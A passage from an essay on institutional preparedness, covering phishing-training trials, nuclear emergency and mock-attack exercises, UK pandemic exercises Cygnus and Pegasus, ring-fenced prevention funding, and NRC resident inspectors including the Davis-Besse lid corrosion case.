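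Planted cases are also not always the best use of money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its subtitle that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Phishing tests

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, messages that imitate an attacker's attempt to steal a password or install malicious software. Anyone who clicks a link in one lands on a page of advice. The theory is that people learn best just after making a mistake.

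In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Four randomly chosen groups got different kinds of training when they clicked, while a fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. Mandatory annual security training did no better, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

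A 1.7-point reduction in the failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who writes to twenty employees and needs only one of them to click. With a failure rate of 10%, roughly the median in the study, the attacker succeeds about 88% of the time. Lowering the rate to 8.3% reduces this to about 82%.

One reason for the weak result is that few staff finished the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several static lessons did worse with each additional one. Staff also knew that their results would not affect their jobs, whereas an airport screener with a poor score has to stop screening.

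The trial can't show whether the fake emails themselves keep people wary, because every group received them, including the untrained one. They might, since an earlier study that Ho and colleagues discuss found that a warning about the consequences of failing again worked as well as training. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from being reminded. If so, the reminders had a modest effect here, because 56% of the staff clicked at least once in eight months.

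Ho and colleagues also found that the number of people fooled depended heavily on the email. A fake password notice fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. If a security manager sends a convincing email in January and a less convincing one in December, training will probably seem to have worked even if it had no effect. The employer can't tell whether training helped without an untrained comparison group.

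### Rehearsing a nuclear accident

Spotting a danger does little good if nobody can act on the warning. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required power plants to rehearse emergencies with state and local authorities.

Each plant must hold a major exercise every two years. The operator writes the scenario and sends it to the Commission beforehand, but the staff taking part don't see it. Controllers feed them false readings and reports of broken equipment. The staff have to decide how serious the accident is, notify the authorities within fifteen minutes, and recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave. Local officials practise opening shelters and directing traffic, though residents don't evacuate.

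The Commission grades the plant's performance, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency grades the response outside it. A serious failure can mean repeating part of the exercise. If emergency preparedness is inadequate and the faults remain after four months, the Commission decides whether the reactor must shut down. Few other drills can lead to such an expensive penalty. Between the big exercises, operators run smaller drills and report how often staff make the key decisions correctly and on time. The plant needs a score of at least 90% to keep the top rating, and this requirement also gives operators a reason to prefer easy scenarios.

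The exercises became predictable. Scenarios tended to build towards a large release of radiation at a convenient hour, and experienced staff could anticipate the next step. In 2011 the Commission changed its rules to make plants vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle. One scenario must involve an armed attack, and another must involve little or no release, so that staff can't just assume the worst and order an evacuation.

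### Mock attacks

The Commission also tests whether guards can defend a plant. In these force-on-force exercises, a mock assault team with laser weapons that register hits tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor fuel. The Commission defines how strong an attacking force a plant must be able to repel, and its inspectors plan the mock attacks. If the guards lose, the plant must add protection before the inspectors leave.

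Before the attacks of September 2001, a plant faced such an exercise only about once every eight years. The General Accounting Office reviewed the programme in 2003 and found several weaknesses. Plants knew the date long in advance and often added guards or barriers for the exercise, so they could pass with defences they didn't normally have. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some of their weapons were unrealistic. Congress responded in 2005 by requiring an exercise at least every three years.

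Operators still get some weeks' notice of a mock attack because complete surprise remains impractical. The plant needs a second shift of guards to protect it from real attackers during the exercise, and a guard who mistook the mock team for a real one could kill somebody. The mock attackers have also not always been independent of the guards they test. In 2004 the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to manage the mock attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half the plants.

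Tests at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee show why that arrangement worried people. In June 2003 guards there won all four mock battles, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards had seen the simulations beforehand. Former guards said that similar cheating went back to the 1980s. The results were falsely reassuring, as with the exam file at Charleston, but this time a manager noticed because they were too good.

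### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued more broadly that organizations often write "fantasy documents" when they face a disaster they have little experience of and little real ability to control. These plans look like practical blueprints, but their main effect is to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that somebody is in control. The planners may be sincere, as they often treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. American civil defence officials, for example, based their plans for evacuating cities before a nuclear war partly on hurricane evacuations.

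One of Clarke's cases is the plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound. Under the plan, the pipeline consortium would have equipment at a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the response barge was out of service and took more than twice that long to arrive. The consortium also had far less equipment than a spill that size required.

Exercises can also be fantasies, in which officials choose a scenario they can handle, play their parts competently and announce that the country is ready. But another of Clarke's cases suggests that an exercise can expose the flaws in a plan. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island needed an evacuation plan, but the county and state refused to take part, so the company proposed that its own employees direct traffic. It rehearsed the plan in 1986, and the plant's opponents took the results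 to a federal licensing board, which ruled that they revealed fundamental flaws. Shoreham never entered commercial service. The rehearsal mattered because opponents who wanted to find faults could examine it, and because a licence depended on the outcome.

### From Cygnus to Pegasus

Britain had a different problem with its pandemic exercises, because the government did too little to fix the weaknesses that one of them revealed. In Exercise Cygnus, about 950 people spent three days in October 2016 responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Most of the work on those lessons was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because officials had moved to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The government didn't publish the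 report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it.

Cygnus also didn't test the early response to an outbreak. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody had to decide whether to close borders or trace contacts. Even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons, it would have been poorly prepared for the decisions of early 2020.

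The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on preparedness in July 2024. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and produce an action plan within six months. It also recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it.

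The three-year interval limits how many participants leave between exercises. If one official in ten leaves each year, about 27% of those who took part in one exercise will have left by the next. Nine years passed between Cygnus and its successor, long enough for about 61% to leave at that rate.

That successor was Exercise Pegasus. A ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025) called it the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, with every government department and the devolved governments taking part. It ran on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, dates the government had announced in advance. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a later statement from UK Parliament. The three days dealt with the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and mitigation once containment had failed. Pegasus therefore covered the early decisions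 that Cygnus had skipped, and used a disease other than influenza.

The government has acted on some of the early findings. In March 2026 it published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on them and replaces an influenza strategy from 2011. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reported that about £1 billion of investment in health protection backs the new strategy. But the follow-up has been slower than the Inquiry wanted. According to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a final phase on recovery would take place that summer, with the report to follow in winter. The full findings would then appear more than a year after the three main days.

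The proposal for an independent body has made less progress. In January 2023 ministers had already declined to create a similar body, an office for preparedness and resilience proposed by a Lords committee (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). In a speech in July 2026, a member of the Lords was still asking for an arm's-length body to mark "the Government's homework" (reproduced in Westminster Brief, *Defence Readiness Bill*).

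Four months later, another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, said in *Are we ready?* (2026) that the government "appears complacent" and that current resilience plans are largely out of date because they deal with one emergency at a time rather than several that trigger each other. The committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a senior official to support that minister, and regular testing of plans, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). The two posts would make it clear who is responsible, but both would be inside the government whose preparations they were judging.

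The public can at least see more than it could after Cygnus. The Cabinet Office now runs a public dashboard that tracks the Inquiry's recommendations, described in its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025, updated late November 2026). But unless the government also publishes a list of the faults that Pegasus revealed, with an owner and a deadline for each, outsiders will struggle to tell whether anyone has fixed them.

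### What makes a drill worth running

Surprise matters most in tests of whether people are paying attention. A planted X-ray image can appear at any moment and costs almost nothing, so airports can test screeners on an ordinary day. A national exercise takes months of planning and needs ministers' time, so officials know it is coming. It can usefully show that they know what to do when they expect an emergency, but it provides little evidence of whether they would notice one coming. Keeping the scenario secret restores only part of the surprise.

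Drills and planted test cases have to vary to be realistic. Becker's volunteers improved only at finding what the experimenters had planted, and nuclear staff learned how their exercises usually unfold. Pegasus may have the same effect if the next exercise also involves a single new virus that spreads while everything else works. Somebody outside the planning team should probably choose some of the scenarios, including a few that the organization expects to fail.

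Having outsiders grade the tests helps prevent flattering results. An organization can get these without anyone cheating, for example by choosing an easier phishing email or putting extra guards on duty the week of a drill. If the pass rate is close to 100%, an inspector should therefore ask for harder tests before accepting that the organization is ready.

For large exercises, tracking whether weaknesses get corrected may matter more than any of these. Cygnus identified serious weaknesses more than three years before Covid-19, even though it was neither a surprise nor very realistic. A nuclear plant that does badly has four months to fix the problems before its operating licence is in question. British ministers had no deadline for acting on what Cygnus found, and they could leave its report unpublished.

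## Can money for prevention be protected after the crisis fades?

Fixing the faults an exercise reveals costs money, often for years after the exercise and the disaster that prompted it have left the news. To break the cycle of panic and neglect, some governments have tried ring-fenced funding, which law or budget rules reserve for one purpose so that it doesn't have to compete with other spending each year.

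If a prevention programme has a one in ten chance of losing its money in any quiet year, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten such years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. Ring-fencing means the programme no longer ends if nobody renews it, although a parliament can usually still repeal the protection. If this lowers the yearly risk to one in fifty, the chance of lasting ten years rises to about 82%, and of lasting twenty to 67%.

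### Twenty years of surges

Panic and neglect is easy to trace in the United States, where Congress often pays for outbreaks through separate emergency votes.

| Outbreak | Emergency money | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SARS (2003), then bird flu | President Bush asked for $7.1 billion in late 2005, and Congress approved about $6 billion by mid-2006 | In February 2009 senators removed $870 million for pandemic influenza from an economic stimulus bill, about two months before the next pandemic appeared |
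| Influenza (2009) | Congress approved about $7.7 billion in June 2009 | The national stockpile handed out about 85 million respirator masks and didn't replace most of them before Covid-19 |
| Ebola (2014) | Congress approved $5.4 billion in December 2014 | In 2016 the government moved $510 million of it to fight the Zika virus, because Congress had not yet voted new money |
| Covid-19 (2020) | Congress approved more than $4 trillion, mostly economic relief | In June 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion that agencies had not spent |

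Some of the money that Congress took back was probably surplus, so the last column doesn't measure neglect alone. Better evidence of neglect comes from the federal grants for emergency preparedness in state and local health departments. They fell from about $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2020, a drop of roughly half after inflation. The grants pay for disease investigators, laboratory staff and planners, whom a health department can't recruit and train in the first week of an epidemic.

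### The decline after Covid-19

The same thing is now happening after Covid-19, in several countries at once. At a discussion in December 2025, published as CSIS's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), the health policy expert J. Stephen Morrison said preparedness had already faded as a priority before that year's cuts. Beth Cameron, an adviser on health security, judged that "we" were less prepared for a biological threat than at any time since before the attacks of September 2001. (Cameron has spent a career arguing for this spending, so this isn't a neutral verdict.)

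*Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that American states and localities have lost an estimated $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. In March 2025, the federal health department said it was cancelling Covid-era grants worth the same amount. Some of that money was for Covid-19 itself, and a court blocked the cancellation in the states that sued, so the figure probably overstates the permanent loss of preparedness.

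Britain announced in March 2026 that it would stop paying into the Pandemic Fund, an international fund that helps poorer countries prepare. According to the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026), the government was cutting aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pandemic Fund* (2026), a minister said that Britain would continue to support preparedness through other bodies, including the World Health Organization.

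Germany's draft budget for 2027 comes close to a natural experiment on ring-fencing, because the health ministry would cut its discretionary funding while still paying compulsory dues. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the ministry's flexible fund for international public health would fall by 15.3% to €47.33 million. Germany's compulsory dues to the WHO would rise slightly, from €34.32 million to €34.39 million. Total government spending would rise by 5.9% to €555.4 billion, mainly because of defence. The cut would save about €8.5 million, less than 0.002% of that total, so affordability can't be the whole explanation.

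Even compulsory dues can be lost, because a country can leave. The United States was the WHO's largest funder until it withdrew. The WHO's emergency fund, which pays for the first days of a response, relies on donations and is in worse financial shape. It paid out $55.5 million in 2024 but received $22 million, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025). In May 2026, during an Ebola outbreak, a WHO official called the fund "dangerously low", as Health Policy Watch's *Mandates or Markets?* reported.

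World leaders had a chance to renew their commitments at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, but countries couldn't agree on the draft declaration that day. The draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), acknowledged that the world was "still insufficiently prepared". ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026) reported that the United States objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to a proposed system for sharing virus samples, while the European Union wanted more accountability and efficiency in financing. The EU's speech, EEAS's *EU General Statement* (2026), welcomed the text's support for the Pandemic Fund but complained of "setbacks" elsewhere.

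The European objections were less serious than the American ones. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against. No EU country voted against it or abstained, according to the count in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). But the declaration isn't binding, so even a unanimous vote would not have protected any country's preparedness budget.

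### Is there too much money already?

Not everyone thinks these cuts are a mistake. An expert panel on pandemic finance set up by the G20, a group of large economies, has asked for far more spending, but REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, thinks the panel's case relies on exaggerated risks. REPPARE gets its funding from the Brownstone Institute, an American organization known for opposing Covid-19 lockdowns, and its doubts about Covid-19 vaccines contradict most of the research. But its main argument about money doesn't depend on its funding or its views on vaccines.

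In *Closing the Deal?*, von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate that epidemics and pandemics killed about 19,000 people a year, adjusted to today's population, in the 50 years before Covid-19. They compare this with more than 600,000 deaths a year from malaria and about 1.2 million from tuberculosis. They put yearly spending on malaria at $3.9 billion, while the panel's first report called for at least $34 billion a year more for pandemics. They add that part of the apparent rise in outbreaks may come from better tests, which identify new diseases that doctors would once have missed.

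The 19,000 figure is weak because it stops just before Covid-19, the worst pandemic in a century. Adding the 7.5 million deaths reported to the WHO, and five more years, raises the average to about 154,000 deaths a year. Using the Independent Panel's figure of 28 million excess deaths instead raises it to about 526,000. Because this hazard does most of its damage in rare, enormous events, a quiet half-century is a poor sample of it. The revised averages are still below the death tolls from malaria and tuberculosis, so the group's argument about priorities has some merit.

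The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) estimates expected pandemic losses at an average of over $700 billion a year. The Leeds group objects that this figure relies on epidemics between 1600 and 1945, values an 80-year-old's life the same as a child's, and assumes that governments will respond with lockdowns again. If the panel's estimate is right, spending $34 billion a year pays for itself by preventing about 5% of losses. If the true losses are a tenth as large, it has to prevent about half of them, which is a very demanding target. The dispute therefore affects how much to spend more than whether to spend anything. It also matters for ring-fencing, because an oversized budget is harder to cut once it is protected.

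### A promise until the next spending review

Most preparedness money has no special protection, including the roughly £1 billion behind Britain's 2026 pandemic strategy. Later funding is "subject to future spending reviews", according to Pulse's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy*. The current review sets day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and investment budgets until 2029–30. The strategy's long-term tasks run from 2028 to 2030 and include keeping surveillance systems ready for use. Ministers have therefore promised to cover some running costs before they have the money. A later chancellor could end the programme by leaving it out of the next review.

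### Voting ten years of money at once

The US Congress gave biodefence much firmer backing in 2003. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine, because the government was almost the only possible customer and might have no money by the time one was ready. The Homeland Security appropriations act for 2004 therefore set aside $5.593 billion in one vote, to remain available until September 2013. Money voted now for later years is called an advance appropriation. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set the rules for spending the money.

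Congress did not have to renew the reserve each year, but any later Congress could take money from it with a few lines in an ordinary spending bill. Several did from 2009 onwards, and by 2013 they had removed roughly $2 billion. Much of it went to related work such as earlier-stage drug development and pandemic influenza. The reserve was mainly for buying nearly finished products, and too few products were getting that far. The withdrawals therefore partly made up for limits on the reserve that had been badly chosen, but they also meant that companies could no longer be sure the money would be there.

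The reserve then expired, and Congress did not create another. A 2013 law authorized up to $2.8 billion for the next five years, but an authorization only permits Congress to vote money later. For 2014, Congress voted $255 million, less than half the old reserve's average of about $560 million a year.

Moving pandemic spending into security budgets may not protect it. BioShield was a security programme from the start, and Congress still took money from it. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that officials and drug company executives at a meeting in October 2026 urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence". The G20 panel wants 0.5% to 1% of defence and security budgets to go to related work. Defence budgets are growing, so this might bring in money for a while.

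### Permanent money that pays for something else

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, went further than BioShield. It created the Prevention and Public Health Fund with mandatory spending, which continues every year without a new vote and has no end date. The act provided $500 million for 2010, rising to $2 billion a year from 2015.

A permanent fund of this kind is a tempting target because Congress often pays for new measures by cutting something else to balance the cost over the next decade. Cutting a fund that has been promised $2 billion a year can cover a large part of that cost, and the people who will lose out don't yet know it. In February 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion from the fund's next nine years to help prevent a cut in doctors' fees under Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans. The 21st Century Cures Act took another $3.5 billion in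 2016, largely to help pay for medical research and other health programmes. For 2019 the law provided $900 million before automatic cuts, instead of the $2 billion first promised.

In 2013 the administration also used about $450 million from the fund to help people enrol in the new health insurance. Congress used the fund to pay for existing programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which made it easier to trim the agency's ordinary budget. A ring-fenced fund can therefore survive while total spending on its purpose stays flat or falls.

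Because the fund was permanent, it outlasted BioShield's reserve, but its $900 million a year is less than half the amount intended.

### A charge on fuel and electricity

Finland pays for its emergency reserves from a fund outside the state budget, so the finance ministry doesn't have to budget for them each year. A specialized agency manages this National Emergency Supply Fund, which covers stocks of fuel, grain, medical supplies and other essentials, and backup arrangements with industry. The money comes from a small charge on fuel and electricity, less than a cent on a litre of petrol.

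Finland's parliament could still pass a law to lower the charge or redirect the money. But the charge is too small for most drivers to notice, so abolishing it would win few votes. The fund still had money and stockpiles when Covid-19 arrived after decades without a major crisis.

The agency's purchasing failed in 2020. It released masks from its stockpile in March, then rushed to buy more and agreed to pay about €10 million to two Finnish business people with little record in medical supplies. The first masks to arrive from China were not good enough for hospital use, and the agency's chief executive lost the job. Decades of secure income had kept the warehouses stocked but had not given the agency practice in buying medical equipment in an emergency.

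### Dutch dikes

Dutch water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, maintain dikes and levy their own taxes. There are now 21, each with an elected board. The national government can't spend their income on schools or tax cuts unless it changes the law. The water boards also drain land and treat sewage, so residents get something for their money even in years without floods.

The water boards' independent taxes did not prevent the flood of February 1953, which killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The country had a couple of thousand boards then, many of them small. They had reliable income, but many had too little of it, and nobody forced them to meet a common standard. Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water service, had warned since the 1930s that dikes in the southwest were too low, but repairs had to compete with defence and then with rebuilding after the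 war. The country later merged most of the boards.

The newer national system is meant to prompt action before a disaster. In 2008 a government committee proposed a Delta Fund for flood protection and fresh water, financed by loans and natural gas revenue so that it would not depend on yearly budget negotiations. The government accepted the fund but paid for it from the ordinary budget. Under a law in force since 2012, the fund has a planning horizon of roughly fourteen years. An independent Delta Commissioner proposes a programme of works every year, and the government presents it to parliament with the national budget.

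A minister can still propose a smaller Delta Fund in any budget, and parliament can approve it by an ordinary vote. In that respect the fund is less secure than Finland's. However, Dutch law requires each stretch of the main flood defences to meet its own safety standard by 2050, and the national government and the water boards split the cost of strengthening them equally. If a minister cuts the money, the Commissioner can show parliament which dikes will miss the deadline, and the water boards will object because they have already budgeted for their half. The fund has paid for dike works for more than a decade, although there has been no flood on the scale of 1953 for more than seventy years.

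### Pooling money between countries

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has almost none of this protection. Since its launch in 2022, it has given grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. The Independent Panel reported that the fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024 and awarded $855 million to 47 projects. The G20 panel had proposed $10 billion a year.

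This fund can run out of money if donors stop giving, even if no government diverts its money. The United States supplied $700 million of the first $2 billion. By May 2025 donors had promised $1 billion towards the next $2 billion, of which $667 million was to come from the United States. Without the American share the fund would have had $333 million, a sixth of its target, and The Independent Panel considered its survival uncertain. Pooling contributions from many donors does little to protect a fund when one of them supplies two-thirds of the money. Britain left the fund less than a year later.

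These decisions matter most in the poorest countries. According to the G20 High Level Independent Panel, outside sources paid for 78% of preparedness spending in low-income countries in 2022. Ministers in London answer to British voters, but when they cut Britain's contribution, the laboratory that closes may be on another continent.

More than 80 developing countries have proposed an approach closer to Finland's, in which companies that earn revenue from shared virus samples and genetic data would pay up to 1.5% of that revenue into a dedicated fund. European countries want to keep a way for companies to use genetic data without signing a binding contract. The talks have stalled, and WHO members are due to return to the question in May 2027. Viroj Tangcharoensathien, a negotiator who doubts the market-based alternatives, has warned that regular contributions under the treaty might be too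 small for a very large emergency, Health Policy Watch reported.

### What a protected fund can waste

After SARS, Ontario stockpiled masks and other protective equipment for the next epidemic, but it had no good system for using old stock and replacing it. In 2017 the province's auditor general reported that more than 80% of the stockpile had expired. Britain now plans what it calls "dynamic" stockpiling, in which hospitals use supplies in their ordinary work before they expire and the government replaces them. This reduces waste, but it works only for items that hospitals use in quiet years, which rules out smallpox vaccine.

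Money also can't guarantee a competent supplier. In 2004 the US health department used BioShield to order 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small company, for $877.5 million. VaxGen ran into technical trouble, and the department cancelled the contract two years later. The government lost little money because it had agreed to pay mainly on delivery, but it got no vaccine.

Rigid rules have another drawback. A fund that can buy only finished drugs may be useless when early research is what's lacking, and a fund for influenza may not suit a coronavirus. The Leeds group makes a similar criticism of the Pandemic Fund, which pays for surveillance and laboratories but not for broader improvements in health care. A health minister also can't move protected money to malaria or clean water, however urgent those become. A sensible compromise is probably to fix the fund's purpose,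 allow some freedom over methods, and have outside reviewers regularly assess the fund, with the power to recommend shrinking it.

Amanda Glassman, a development bank adviser and a member of the G20 panel, argued in the CSIS discussion for tracking results as well as money. Edinburgh Infectious Diseases (2026) describes an editorial in which two public health researchers say that preparedness also needs skilled staff, public trust and good working relationships between organizations. A budget line can keep its full value for twenty years while experienced staff leave and nobody replaces them. An auditor who checks only whether the money arrived will miss this, which is one reason to fund surprise tests of the staff from the same budget.

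### Which funds lasted?

Five funds are too few to prove much, and the two that held up best are in countries with unusual reminders of danger. Finland has a long border with Russia, and about a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Perhaps voters there would have protected the money under any rules. But rules seem to matter too, because in the German budget the same politicians treated two similar sums differently depending on whether payment was compulsory.

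A separate source of income seems to protect prevention money best. Finland's charge and the Dutch water taxes raise money without taking it from another minister's budget, so nobody gains much by trying to cut them. BioShield and the American prevention fund drew large sums from general revenue, which Congress could spend on other things without raising a tax. Their legal status protected them less than it appeared to, since one ordinary bill could change either.

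Prevention money is also easier to protect when a cut immediately and visibly hurts someone. Water boards notice when the state stops paying its half of the cost of a dike, whereas the future beneficiaries of a prevention fund can't lobby for it. A legal standard can also help make cuts visible, because a smaller budget then produces a list of dikes that fail the standard. The history before 1953 shows why the standard matters even where the income is secure.

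Britain's pandemic money depends on general taxation, and no such standard applies to it. Ministers plan to have a draft bill ready by March 2027 that would apply to any pandemic disease. Its stated purpose is to help with the response, but it would also be a good place to set a minimum level of laboratory capacity, trained staff and usable stock that later governments would have to maintain.

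## What do permanent inspectors add, and how do they weaken?

A legal minimum for laboratories, dikes or reactors does little good unless somebody checks that operators meet it. Governments usually give this job to an inspectorate, a public body whose staff examine hazardous operations and can require changes. Inspectors have a legal right of entry, and their whole job is to look for faults, with no production work to compete for their time. They follow a schedule that doesn't depend on a recent accident, and some can shut an operation down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does all of this. After a long quiet period, it is also cutting its routine inspections by more than a third, so it is a current test of whether an inspectorate can stay effective when the safety record is good.

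### Two inspectors with an office at the plant

Every American nuclear power site has at least two resident inspectors, who work full time from an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector* page. They can walk into any part of the plant, read the operator's internal fault reports and watch the control room crew. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and radiation protection. This work makes up the baseline programme, which every plant gets however good its record. Until 2025 it took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site.

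An inspector who spends years beside the same people may come to trust them too much. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* therefore requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and managers to assess the residents' objectivity in each annual review. The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. In September 2025 it raised the limit from seven years to ten because it had trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Longer stays let inspectors learn the plant better but also give them more time to get used to its faults.

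The plants pay for nearly all of this through hourly charges for inspections and an annual fee. This resembles Finland's charge on fuel, except that the NRC can't spend the money until Congress approves its budget. The federal government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted inspections. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC rated itself red, the worst of three ratings, on completing its baseline inspections that year.

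### From a finding to a shutdown

Since 2000 the NRC has used a system called the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to watch each plant. Inspectors' findings get a colour according to how much the fault raised the risk of core damage, meaning overheating that damages the reactor's fuel. (Security and emergency planning have their own scales.)

| Colour | Added risk of core damage per reactor-year |
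|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Plants also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC grades in the same colours. The results place each plant in one of five columns. A plant with only Green results stays in the first column and gets the baseline programme. A single White result normally moves it to the second, where the NRC sends extra inspectors to investigate the cause (NRC, 2017). Worse results lead to wider inspections and involve more senior officials, and a plant in the fifth column is not allowed to operate.

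Fixing these responses in advance helps keep inspectors vigilant, because a regional manager doesn't need courage to treat a respected plant differently. The threat of closure is also real. In 1987, before this system existed, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But the columns reflect only faults that somebody has found and graded, so a plant with a serious fault that nobody has noticed gets the same rating as a sound one.

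### Do inspections prevent harm?

The best evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, because California's safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, and the researchers found no effect on employment or wages.

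A larger trial by the same researchers, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, had a less clear result. The federal safety agency had picked some of these workplaces for inspection by lottery between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over that year and the next three, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably a little low, since the agency later inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 injuries, so if the effect is real, preventing one serious injury cost roughly $4,250. Johnson, Levine and Toffel later estimated the effect of the federal inspections at 9% over five years in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness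 through Better Targeting* (2023). They also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries modestly. The trials are weaker evidence about disasters, since BP's managers could learn nothing about the danger of a blowout from a low injury rate. The trials also tested occasional visits instead of a permanent presence. Reactor accidents are far too rare for such a trial, so the evidence on resident inspectors comes from individual cases, the best known of which is a failure.

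### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this kind of reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurized water, and its designers had not intended it to contain the pressure.

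Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. There were many clues, including rust-coloured deposits on the lid and air filters that clogged every couple of days instead of about once a month. But small leaks of boric acid were common, and plant staff had come to regard the deposits as a cleaning problem. The NRC's inspector general later found that the residents had known about deposits on the lid in 2000 but had not followed up. This was another case of the normalization of deviance, which had spread from the operator to its inspectors.

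The power to close the plant didn't help much either. In late 2001 NRC staff were worried about cracked nozzles at similar plants and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. The inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost strongly influenced the NRC's decision.

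In April 2002, a month after workers found the hole, the NRC held a public meeting on the plant's performance in the previous year. It rated Davis-Besse among the best in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC. A top rating seems to have meant little, because by the group's figures, an average of 46 of the 58 reactors in the first two of the NRC's four regions were in the first column, the top rating, between 2000 and 2010.

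### Selling leases and policing the rigs

Unlike the NRC, the Minerals Management Service made money from the industry it inspected. Until 2010 it inspected offshore rigs while also selling the drilling leases and collecting the royalties, which brought in billions of dollars a year. Former directors told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that royalty matters had taken up most of their time.

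The agency had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with ten for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast. Some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from the industry, and one carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. After the spill, the government divided the agency into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

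Congress had dealt with the same conflict in nuclear power 35 years earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and the NRC began work in 1975 solely as a regulator. Some of the promotion may be returning. In a press release, the NRC (2026) describes its purpose as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society".

### Boeing checks Boeing

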